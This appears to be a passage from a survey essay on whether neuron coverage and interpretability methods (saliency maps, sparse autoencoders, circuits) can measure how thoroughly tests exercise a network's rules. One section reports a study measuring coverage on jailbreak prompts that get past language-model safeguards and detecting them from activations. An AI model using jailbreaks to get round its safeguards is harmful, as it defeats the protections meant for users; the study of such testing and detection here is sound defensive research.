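Averaged over all criteria and models, errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than noise did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors do affect coverage, but the effect is too small to be of much use. A tester who saw strong neuron activation coverage rise by 22 points could not tell whether the new texts had exposed thousands of errors or none.

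Coverage did much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of the 33 configurations. This is reassuring but not very useful, because a tester can check class balance by counting the model's answers, without looking at any neurons.

The other comparison, which is harder to replace with a simple count, sets a varied collection of real texts against two artificial suites made by altering a small subset of them. One suite is the same size as the original collection and the other is larger. Coverage was highest for the real texts and lowest for the smaller artificial suite in 26 of 33 configurations. Only neuron boundary, strong neuron activation and causality-aware coverage gave this order on every model, while the two versions of NLC gave it in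 only three of their six configurations. Testers can therefore use coverage as a warning that a suite consists largely of near-copies, although Kim and colleagues would object that diversity and coverage are different properties.

The results varied little with model size, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 2 (7 billion). That gives some reason to expect similar results for larger models, but nobody has tested the criteria this way on a current one.

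### Prompts that get past a model's safeguards

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found a clearer difference for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They measured coverage on four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They started each experiment with 1,500 ordinary prompts, then either added 500 prompts of another kind or replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts with them.

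They measured two types of layer separately. Attention layers combine information from different parts of a text, and MLP layers then process the result at each position. The table shows the average change in neuron coverage, relative to the 1,500 ordinary prompts:

| Change to the suite | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Add 500 paraphrases | +3.2% | +0.9% |
| Add 500 plain harmful requests | +6.2% | +2.4% |
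| Add 500 jailbreaks | +15.2% | +3.0% |
| Replace 500 with paraphrases | −4.0% | −3.6% |
| Replace 500 with plain harmful requests | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Replace 500 with jailbreaks | +10.7% | −0.5% |

The replacements are more informative than the additions because they keep the suite at 1,500 prompts. In the attention layers, but not in the MLP layers, jailbreaks covered more neurons than the ordinary prompts they replaced, so a tester's conclusion would depend on which layers they measured.

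The choice of criterion matters too. The number of top-k patterns, which are combinations of the most active neurons, rose by 33% in the attention layers whether the 500 extra prompts were paraphrases or jailbreaks. Nearly every prompt produced its own pattern, even with k set to 1, so the count mostly reflected the number of prompts.

It is also unclear what the rise in the attention layers measures. It appeared even in the two models that had no safety training and so had few safeguards to get past. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates of jailbreak prompts may partly explain the rise. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would have shown how much of it came from the templates alone.

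They also used neuron activations to classify individual prompts as ordinary or jailbreak, with an average accuracy of 93.6%. This is useful and doesn't require knowing what the neurons mean. It shows that activations contain information about a single prompt, but it doesn't show that a coverage percentage measures how well a whole test suite tests a model's safeguards.

### Raising coverage on purpose

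Earlier work on images gave more discouraging results. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised neuron coverage to see whether they would find more errors. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activity spread evenly over the neurons in a layer. In simplified form, the Carlini-Wagner version looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

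$$A(x + \delta) + \lVert \delta \rVert + \lambda \sum_l D(\text{out}_l(x + \delta),\, U)$$

The first term is low when the network gives a wrong answer, and the second keeps the change small. The third measures how far the activations in each layer l are from a uniform distribution U. A higher λ puts more weight on spreading the activations evenly, which generally raises neuron coverage.

Researchers generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that read digits, classified colour images or steered cars. For each combination of network, attack (two) and activation threshold (four), they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations came from one digit-reading network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and they were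 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5. The correlation for the same network and attack was −0.67 at a threshold of 0.

Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Only 1 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness was strongly positive, and 44 were negative. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage could make the network predict those classes more often.

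This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as the goal of a search. It is weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing tests, because the extra term competes with the search for errors. As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. An algorithm that also has to spread activity evenly will fool the network less often, even if coverage and errors are correlated in test suites not optimised this way. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they found a lack of correlation, not of causation, and that they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

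### Comparing suites of equal size

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, first checked the kind of comparison used in DeepGauge, where adding adversarial examples to ordinary images raised coverage. On ResNet-20, 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.5%. At least in this case, the larger number of images could explain the whole increase seen with adversarial examples.

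Their main experiment therefore kept the size of the suites fixed. For each of nine networks and each applicable attack, they made 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, with a randomly chosen share of altered inputs in each. They then calculated the rank correlation between that share and coverage. These are some of the results for the Carlini-Wagner attack:

| Network and data | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong neuron activation | Surprise coverage |
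|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Across the 29 combinations of network and attack, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the criteria that count parts of the network, with a correlation of at least 0.4 in five combinations. In a smaller experiment with 200 test suites for one network, sign-sign coverage, the criterion modelled on MC/DC, had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs.

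On the same tests, two coverage criteria can correlate with fault finding in opposite directions. For one driving network tested on images with parts blocked out, the correlation was −0.99 for k-multisection coverage and 0.81 for strong neuron activation coverage. This could happen if the altered images push activations above the training range, where only the second criterion counts them. The difference between the scores would then reflect where the activations fall rather than how well each suite tests the network.

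Surprise coverage, which measures how unfamiliar inputs are compared with the training data, performed better. The density-based version had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine networks. But it did poorly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, whose images are harder to classify, and it was very sensitive to the upper limit the tester chooses. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for LeNet-5 in the table and from 0.68 to −0.86 for ResNet-20. Testers can't reliably choose the right limit unless they already know which inputs cause errors.

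They also tried suites with only ordinary inputs. None of the criteria had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of errors, and about 74% of the correlations were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against the criteria than it seems, because random suites from the same collection contain similar numbers of errors. LeNet-5 gets 1.3% of MNIST images wrong, so a random suite of 1,000 images contains about 13 errors, usually between 9 and 17, and even a good predictor would have little variation to detect. Li and colleagues had found the same lack of correlation for natural inputs a year earlier.

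### Robustness and retraining

Developers might also hope that testing to high coverage leads to a better network. Programmers fix the bugs that tests reveal, and network developers often do something similar by adding the failed inputs to the training data and retraining. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether higher coverage goes with a better network, using 25 image classifiers. They retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from three attacks, which gave them 100 networks including the originals.

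They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a change in the input can alter the network's output, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest input change that could produce a different answer. When they ran the standard test images through all the networks, neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant and a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29.

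We can learn little about testing from this comparison, because it keeps the tests fixed and changes the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl explain in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* why coverage scores are hard to compare across networks. A single input can activate nearly all of a network's sigmoid neurons at a threshold of 0, because their outputs are always positive. The same input activates fewer tanh neurons, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. The two networks could therefore have different coverage scores even if they were equally accurate and equally well tested.

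Dong and colleagues compared how much adversarial examples raised coverage with how much retraining on them improved robustness. They found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion, and top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 correlated negatively with improvements in the CLEVER score. Their explanation is that fixing a bug changes a known part of a program, while retraining can produce a very different network. A test may therefore expose a real error without helping developers repair it.

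In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan and colleagues compared two ways of generating test images. A coverage-driven method keeps altered images that raise coverage. A gradient-based method calculates which small pixel changes are most likely to cause an error. The coverage-driven method found fewer errors and improved robustness less. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the study and reached the same conclusion.

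The replication also gives some support to the coverage-driven method. Retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the errors that the coverage-driven method had found, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error. Yang and colleagues got the same result when they restricted the coverage-driven method to differentiable changes, which a gradient can follow, so abrupt changes do not seem to fully explain the difference. They conclude that such errors need their own defences. But this does not show that the coverage score made the difference, because another way of choosing among the same altered images might have found similar errors.

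### Adversarial examples are not a count of faults

Most of these studies use adversarial examples in place of faults because adversarial examples are easy to produce in large numbers. Byun and colleagues argue that this confuses two goals. A network that mistakes a mule for a donkey has failed to generalise from its training data, whereas one that mistakes a donkey for a cat after someone has carefully altered the pixels is vulnerable to attack. They compare this to the difference between checking whether software does its job and checking whether an intruder can break into it. A coverage criterion that is useful for one goal could be useless for the other.

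The number of errors can also be a poor measure of the number of faults. Suppose suite A contains 40 photographs that a classifier gets wrong, all of dogs on sofas, and suite B contains 10, with two from each of five unrelated problems. Suite B exposes more faults even though it has fewer errors. A coverage criterion that ranked B higher would be right, but it would look wrong in a study that counts errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sort errors by the underlying problem, which would take a lot of manual work. Using the 101 faulty networks that Kim and colleagues built would avoid this difficulty, because each has a known mistake.

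Novelty distorts the results in the opposite direction, making coverage look better at finding errors than it is. An unusual input can raise coverage whether or not the network handles it correctly, and most adversarial examples are unusual. This can explain both the early reports that adversarial examples raise coverage and the tiny difference that remained when Ren and colleagues added harmless noise for comparison. Errors can also occur on inputs that produce familiar activations. In the faulty version of the max network described earlier, the test (1, 3) gives a wrong answer without activating any new neuron.

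These problems do not rule out a criterion that predicts natural faults well, but they are not evidence for one. Byun and colleagues tested several criteria on nine networks, focusing on generalisation rather than attacks. The results depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings. Their own criterion, which measures variety among the inputs and ignores the network, was about as effective as those that count neurons.

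### What defenders of coverage can reply

A weak correlation with fault detection does not by itself make coverage worthless. Statement coverage for ordinary programs also correlates weakly with fault detection among suites of equal size, yet few developers would abandon it. But statement coverage also shows an engineer which lines still need a test. Neuron coverage lacks this second use, so its value depends much more on how well it predicts fault detection.

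Another reply is that the negative results mostly concern older criteria. A newer one, the path coverage of Xie and colleagues, rose fairly steadily with the share of errors. But their graphs do not show how large the rise was, and the results for language models show that a consistent difference can be very small.

The best reply is that coverage can guide a search even if it is a poor grade for a finished suite. Ren and colleagues tested this by starting from 1,000 texts and generating 10,000 altered ones, using changes such as replacing words with synonyms. When an altered text raised coverage without fooling the model, the guided search kept it and altered it further. The results for classification tasks were:

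| Guide | Adversarial examples per 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share of adversarial examples from 15.89% to 20.45%. That is 29% more adversarial examples for about four and a half minutes of extra computing, which a tester may well consider worthwhile. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 examples. On translation and summarising tasks, the combined criteria also reduced output quality more than random changes did, but this took over two hours.

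Ren and colleagues plausibly argue that a weak signal can add up over many rounds of selection, but some of the gain may come from altering the same text several times. The guided search could do this, while the random method altered the original texts. The combined guide kept a text if any of the three scores rose, so it would have kept more texts for further changes. A search that kept the same number of texts at random would show how much the coverage scores contributed.

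Together, the results do not support using a coverage score to predict how many faults a test suite will find. The correlations are often weak, and their sign can change with the network, the threshold or the type of alteration. There is better evidence for the narrower uses of detecting suites with little variety and choosing which inputs a search should alter next.

### Why a better predictor would not be enough

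Researchers may still find a coverage criterion that predicts faults reliably. If coverage under that criterion had a correlation of 0.9 with the number of errors found, across many networks and many kinds of natural error, a tester could expect a suite with 90% coverage to expose more errors than a suite of the same size with 70%, and could use the score to choose between them. But the tester would not know which rules the uncovered 10% belonged to, or whether it corresponded to any rule at all.

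For example, two test suites for a classifier of dogs and cats might both have 90% coverage and find the same number of errors, so a prediction of that number from coverage would be right for both. But one suite might have no photographs of dogs on sofas, and the other none of cats on grass. The testers would need to add different photographs to each suite, and they could not work out which ones from the coverage score.

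Larger test suites generally find more faults, in both programs and neural networks. The number of tests therefore helps predict how many faults a suite will find, but knowing that a suite contains 1,000 tests doesn't show what share of the rules it exercises.

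## Do explanation methods recover the rules a model uses?

Measuring what share of a network's rules the tests exercised requires a list of those rules. Explanation methods are the main candidate for producing that list, so a coverage score based on them can be no more reliable than the explanations. Their reliability depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model performs. Faithfulness is hard to check because people who cannot read a network's rules have nothing to compare the explanation with.

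### Explanations that barely depend on the network

Many explanation methods for image classifiers produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to the answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such heatmaps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. In the other, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels, so that it learned nothing about what the images showed. A faithful heatmap should change a lot in both cases.

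According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed the checks. Many produced a sensible-looking heatmap of a handwritten zero even when the network did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any trained model. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still misrepresent the computation.

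*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) applied similar tests to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind path coverage. The method's basic rule allows negative relevance, but a popular variant passes back only positive contributions. Using 200 images, the paper compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen one. The positive-only variant produced almost identical heatmaps, scoring close to 1 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Methods without this flaw scored 0.4 to 0.8.

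A small invented example shows why. Suppose a neuron passes 60% of its relevance to one neuron in the layer below and 40% to another, and its neighbour does the reverse. This is what happens if the relevance starts entirely on one or the other and every layer works the same way:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on neuron 1 | All relevance starts on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
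| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the starting point has little effect on the result, even though the starting point is what distinguishes an explanation of "cat" from an explanation of "dog". Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens in any long enough chain of layers whose shares are never negative. Negative shares can prevent it. For example, shares of 150% and −50% would double the gap between the two columns at every layer.

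They also started with two random sets of relevances near the output and measured how closely the results agreed near the input. For the positive-only rule, the agreement was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. Common variants that give negative contributions a smaller weight had the same problem, but the basic rule did not.

### Which rule the coverage criteria use

These results matter little for Gerasimou and colleagues' criterion, which counts combinations of important neurons. They use the basic rule for fully connected layers and usually measure the last hidden layer. There, a neuron's relevance is essentially its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class, so there is no long chain of layers where information could get lost.

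The choice of rule matters more for Xie and colleagues, who select neurons in every layer. They describe relevance propagation as requiring the relevances in each layer to add up to the score. Both the basic rule and the positive-only rule meet this requirement, so the description doesn't show which one they used. One of their results is circumstantial evidence for the positive-only rule. Only neurons with positive relevance can join a path, and at the widest setting, the paths in their ImageNet network contained 98.8% of the neurons. The basic rule would normally give many neurons negative relevance, which would keep them out of the paths.

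If Xie and colleagues used a positive-only rule, the early part of a path would depend on the image but hardly at all on the class being explained. Images of the same class would still have similar paths, because they look alike and activate similar neurons. The similarity they found within classes would then be weaker evidence of shared decision logic. Someone could check this by calculating paths for "cat" and "dog" on the same image and comparing them layer by layer.

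One proposed fix uses the basic rule in the final layers and a different rule in the earlier ones. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights of VGG-16 then changed its heatmaps, but mostly in how bright each region was rather than in which details were highlighted. Another fix subtracts the heatmap for all other classes, which makes explanations more specific to a class but does not restore the lost information.

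More recently, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the heatmaps should be read as showing which information in the input the network used, rather than how important each input is. Read this way, the heatmaps may still be useful for some purposes, but not for path coverage, which needs the scores to rank neurons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the propagation rule or the baseline for comparison. At the least, researchers should report the propagation rule with a path coverage score, just as they should report the threshold with neuron coverage.

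### Why switching neurons off proves little

Xie and colleagues found that a network usually keeps its answer when only the neurons on a critical decision path still work. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) show that such evidence can be misleading. They examined methods that look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a network's output, and wrote an algorithm that meets this goal while deliberately choosing irrelevant neurons.

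In a test on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, an algorithm designed to fail kept a tenth of the neurons. About 69% of those neurons had been inactive on the image until the algorithm removed other neurons. An existing method not designed to fail also selected such neurons, about 8% of the total at the better of two starting settings.

An invented network with three neurons shows how this can happen. Neuron a has an activation of 2. Two later neurons compute p = relu(a) and q = relu(2 − a), and the output is p + q. Normally p is 2 and q is 0, so the output is 2. If we switch off a, p becomes 0 and q becomes 2, so the output is still 2 but now comes from q instead of p.

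Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by how much each contributes to the output of the intact network. In their visualisations for a picture of a bird, the top neuron chosen by contribution-based methods responded to the bird's eye, while those chosen by pruning methods responded to unrelated patterns. Xie and colleagues' method selects neurons by contribution and gives inactive neurons no relevance, so it avoids this failure. But if a network gives the same answer after some neurons are removed, that is still poor evidence that the remaining neurons produced the answer in the intact network.

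An answer that changes without the path is also weak evidence. The max network shows this even when we switch off one neuron at a time:

| Neuron switched off | Output for (3, 1), normally 3 | Output for (1, 3), normally 3 |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x − y) | 1 | 3 |
| relu(y) | 2 | 0 |
| relu(−y) | 3 | 3 |

Switching off relu(y) changes both outputs, although the two inputs follow different rules. The neuron helps calculate the answer in both cases but doesn't determine which rule applies. Switching off relu(x − y) leaves the output for (1, 3) unchanged, even though this neuron's inactivity distinguishes "return y" from "return x". A method that looks only for neurons that contribute to an answer will miss rules that depend on a neuron being inactive.

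Switching off many neurons at once also gives the remaining neurons combinations of inputs they may never have received in training, so the answer may change simply because the network no longer works properly. Better evidence would come from changing one suspected condition at a time and predicting the new answer in advance.

### How one neuron comes to have several meanings

Even a neuron that clearly affects the answer may not stand for one thing, because features can overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature activates two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features:

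| Feature | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 and 2 |
| Fur | 3 and 4 |
| Window | 1 and 3 |
| Petal | 2 and 4 |
| Beak | 1 and 4 |
| Text | 2 and 3 |

Neuron 1 responds to wheels, windows and beaks, which are unrelated. The next layer can still recognise a wheel when neurons 1 and 2 are both active, as long as few features occur together. A picture with a wheel and fur activates all four neurons, and so does a picture with a window and a petal, so the network cannot tell the two pictures apart just from which neurons are active.

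Superposition is a serious problem for neuron coverage. One picture of a wheel and one of fur activate all four neurons and give 100% coverage, although four of the six features are untested. Superposition also makes it risky to name a neuron from the few examples that activate it most strongly. If those examples all show wheels, a tester may call neuron 1 the "wheel neuron" and never learn that it also responds to beaks.

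### Features without a fixed list

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against the idea that every sparse autoencoder finds the same features and that none of these can be divided further. If that idea were true, an autoencoder's dictionary would provide a natural total to measure coverage against.

A technique called stitching moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features capture information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, so its set of features was incomplete. A second technique trains a new autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one. It showed that many features are combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder, so they are not basic units. A larger autoencoder therefore adds some new features and also combines old ones.

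This means no dictionary size gives the correct total for measuring coverage. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for such units by other methods or choose the size that suits their task. The second option works for someone looking for gaps in a test suite, but the coverage percentage still depends on the size chosen.

Sparse autoencoders have other problems that add to the uncertainty. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists duplicate features and features that differ between training runs among the known failures. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports redundant features, and features with several hidden meanings.

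### Features that miss what they seem to detect

Features are named from texts that activate them, and these texts do not show how often a feature stays inactive on similar ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, using a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and had a language model write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

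They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061 after removing those that were too rare or that failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Most of these did well on the new texts. Of the 1,347 that seemed easiest to interpret, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the texts, and 23 (2%) to at most a fifth.

The new texts do not seem to be the problem. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of autoencoder. One known cause is that a general feature, such as "math", may stay inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active.

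An insensitive feature can create a false gap in coverage. Suppose a feature called "harmful requests" has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a test suite contains three harmful requests. If the tests are independent, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of them activates the feature, and "harmful requests" will be listed as untested. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and treat harmful requests as covered after a single activation, which shows only that the test belongs to the subset of harmful requests the feature responds to.

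Based on the 6% figure, such errors would probably affect a minority of well-named features. But the researchers had to leave out almost four fifths of their sample, including the rare features, and rare situations are often the ones a tester most needs to find.

A tester can use the same method as a filter, counting a feature only if it responds to nearly all new texts on its supposed subject. Using this filter with Liu and Deng's test of what changes when a feature is absent would leave fewer features, but the tester would have better reason to trust their names.

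### Circuits that depend on the examples

Researchers typically find the circuit for a behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles, by collecting examples of it and looking for the parts of the network that the behaviour needs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that adding or replacing a few equivalent examples can change the resulting circuit unpredictably. If the circuits changed with the choice of examples, coverage of those circuits would change too.

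Their solution is to run the search many times. In the standard setting for images, each run leaves out each example with a probability of 60%. After 1,000 runs, a neuron belongs to the circuit if the search almost always selected it, with a threshold of 95%, and is excluded if the search almost always rejected it. For any other neuron, the method makes no decision. Anani and colleagues prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these decisions would stay the same after up to r changes to the examples, where

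$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

τ is the threshold and p is the probability of leaving out an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example. With larger collections of examples and other settings, it can cover up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the circuit for following a year with a later one needed 1% of the connections instead of 4%, and both versions were 100% accurate. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, the average circuit for an ImageNet class used 34% of the neurons instead of 70%, and accuracy rose from 83% to 95%.

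On images, the circuits can be more accurate than the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% of the images and the certified circuits 94%. But the test gave each circuit only images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit with such different accuracy may contain what the network has learned about crocodiles, but it does not describe how the network classifies these photographs.

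Stability still helps when measuring coverage, because two testers with slightly different examples would be more likely to count the same units. But a stable method could make the same mistake every time, so stability does not show that the units are the network's rules. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

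Another approach is to prove that a circuit behaves like the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance of the network's output for every input in a region around each example. They remove parts one at a time and use neural network verification software to check whether this requirement still holds.

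They compared the results with circuits that a similar search found by checking only individual inputs. The table shows the share of circuits that met the requirement throughout the region:

| Data | Ordinary search | Search with proof | Average size, ordinary / with proof | Average time, ordinary / with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min |
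| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

The ordinary circuits often stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, and adding a few parts fixed this. However, this takes extra computing time, and current verification software can handle only fairly small networks.

Even perfect agreement may not identify a single mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Six components compute

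$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and the result is always x₂. The circuit containing only v₁ also gives x₂ for every input. So does the circuit containing v₂ and v₄, because x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. Removing either component from this circuit would change its result.

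Both circuits match the network exactly, but one copies x₂ and the other calculates it from x₁ and a comparison. The network contains both computations. Anyone counting circuits would have to decide whether the network has one rule or several, and testing its outputs would not settle the question.

### When the better circuit gets the worse score

Researchers usually use a faithfulness score to choose between possible circuits. To compute it, they replace all signals from outside the circuit and measure how close the output stays to the intact model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit with the better score also better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts.

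They used four tasks for which people had already identified circuits in language models, and ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose models have known mechanisms. Four search methods produced possible circuits, and Geng and colleagues compared pairs of the same size from the same method. The table shows how often the score preferred the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers:

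| Replacement for outside signals | Language models | Models with known mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

On the language models, the score with zeros was only slightly better than chance, since choosing at random would be wrong about half the time. Many of these mistakes were made in choosing between circuits of nearly equal quality. With activations from another prompt, the average loss for each search method on these models was between 0.9 and 2 percentage points.

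Larger mistakes occurred when Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping parts of the known ones. On the task of completing a year, the score with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs the worse circuit was on average 26 points less accurate. Sometimes the score even ranked a worse circuit above the one the benchmark's designers had specified.

This is relevant to critical decision paths because Xie and colleagues also set neurons to zero and used the results to choose the settings that determine the paths. The error rates may differ for image classifiers, but the experiment shows that a search can produce a less accurate description of the model even when it meets its objective better.

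Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to changes outside the circuit, which cause its parts to receive unfamiliar signals. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and tried restoring some of the original signals from outside the circuits, with up to 50 attempts per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one attempt corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs to see how often it reverses the ranking.

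Defenders of intervention tests can respond to this result by keeping more of the original signals, which may make the tests more reliable. The result also makes the boundary of a circuit less clear. If a circuit works only when certain outside signals are present, researchers must decide whether the sources of those signals belong to it.

Matching the model's answers is only a minimum requirement, as the example with x₁ and x₂ shows, and some published circuits do not meet it. The circuit for completing Python documentation gave the same answer as the intact model on only 34% of the test prompts.

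### What a partial description can do

A defender of explanation-based coverage can reply that testers do not need a complete explanation of the network. In the max network, for example, a tester who knows only what relu(x − y) does can choose inputs that cover both rules.

The same approach could work in larger models. If researchers have identified the circuit that makes a language model complete "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year, a tester could check that the prompts exercise that circuit with years both early and late in the century. This would improve on counting all neurons, and the tester would know what each gap meant.

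The mechanisms that researchers identify in a model are more useful as a list of things to test than as the basis for a coverage percentage. Suppose researchers have identified 12 mechanisms and the tests exercise nine of them. The tests then cover 75% of the known mechanisms, but nobody knows whether the model has 15 mechanisms or 15,000. This is like measuring statement coverage for only the few files of a program that someone can read. It helps to know which lines in those files the tests missed, but the percentage doesn't measure coverage of the rest of the program.

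### Networks whose rules are known

The disagreement would be easier to settle with networks whose rules are known in advance, such as the InterpBench models, because a tester could directly measure how many rules each test suite exercises. Geng and colleagues also mention Tracr, which compiles written programs into transformers, and MIB, a benchmark for how well methods locate circuits and the variables a model computes with.

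An experiment on coverage could start with many test suites of equal size for such a network. Running the original program on each test would show which rules it triggers, and the experimenter could compare this with the score from every coverage criterion. The max network is small enough to do this by hand. Its inputs fall into four groups, depending on whether x is larger than y and whether y is positive:

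- A: x is larger, y is positive
- B: x is larger, y is negative
- C: y is larger, y is positive
- D: y is larger, y is negative

There are six ways to build a suite with one test each from two groups. Neuron coverage here uses a threshold of 0, and the last column counts the active and inactive states of each neuron separately:

| Suite | Rules exercised | Neuron coverage | Coverage of both states |
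|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| C and D | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| A and C | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| B and D | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| A and D | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B and C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Average neuron coverage is 83% for the suites that exercise one rule and for those that exercise both. Average coverage of both states is also 83% in each group. In this network, neither score is correlated with the share of rules tested. A criterion that counts only the two states of relu(x − y) would give the exact percentage of rules tested for every suite.

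A serious version of the experiment would need many networks with more rules, and it should include path coverage and feature coverage. The experimenter could also rewrite each network without changing its behaviour and check whether the coverage scores stay the same. Another check would be to plant a fault in one rule and see whether a tester can find it from the reported gaps. These checks would help separate a coverage measure's ability to predict how many errors a test suite finds from its ability to identify which rules the suite leaves out. Most existing studies mix the two together.

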